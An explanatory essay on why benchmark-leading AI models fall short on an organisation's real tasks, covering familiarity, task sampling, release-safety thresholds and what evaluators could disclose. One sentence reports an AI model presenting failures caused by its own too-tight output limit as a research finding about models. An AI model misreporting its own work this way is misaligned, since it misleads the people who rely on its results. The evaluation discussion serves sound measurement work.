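Models that lead on benchmarks can still fall short at real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark results.

The workplace's unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for this gap, because the workplace test differs from familiar benchmarks in many other ways. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October version, which scores work by the share of checklist items it satisfies. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worse on ones that needed judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment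 with an output limit so tight that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. More knowledge of Epoch's tools might not have prevented that mistake.

Even if one model did much better than another at such work, familiarity might not be the reason, because models with similar index scores can have opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessors of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra led because of mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164. Fable would therefore have an advantage in a workplace that needs more programming than mathematics, whatever either model knew about that workplace.

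The number and choice of tasks are also reasons for caution. The October test had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would be about ±18 points. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, which made it more likely that every model would fall short on all the remaining tasks.

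To find out whether unfamiliarity lowered the models' performance, Epoch could quiz them on its data and house style, and give them matched tasks from an organisation whose work they knew well. If they did much better on those tasks, unfamiliarity would be a good explanation.

### When a safety decision depends on the score

Developers use capability tests partly to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. A developer might, for example, add safeguards if an agent can break into more than half of the systems in a test. If the test uses well-known open-source software, it may overstate the threat to a power station that runs unusual control software, though it measures the threat to users of the well-known software fairly.

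Testing an agent only on obscure software, without manuals, may produce a low score that leads the developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. That score is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker could obtain the manual, build a better harness or attack popular software. When the results will inform a release decision, the evaluator should include popular targets and give the agent documentation for the obscure ones.

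Overestimating an agent is the more harmful error when safety depends on the agent doing its job. For example, a company that has tested its security review agent only on popular Python projects may trust it too much with code in an in-house language.

A threshold applies to a model's success rate, not its rank, so familiarity that raises every model's score equally could push a model over the threshold without changing the rankings. Thresholds also require precise estimates, since an estimate of 45%, plus or minus 27 points, can't show that an agent's success rate is below 50%.

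### What to disclose

A reader can judge how far a result extends if the evaluator publishes:

- the claim, including whether it concerns an agent or a model, and a ranking or a success rate
- the population of programs, the method of sampling, and every program left out, with the reason
- each program's popularity, each model's quiz results for it, and any known training in it or in a replica
- how the tasks were matched, with step counts, human times and the testers' previous experience of each program
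- the harness and its version, memory and reasoning settings, step limits, web access and documentation
- success rates for every agent in every program, with the number of tasks and attempts
- intervals that allow for the choice of programs, and a plot of familiarity against human difficulty
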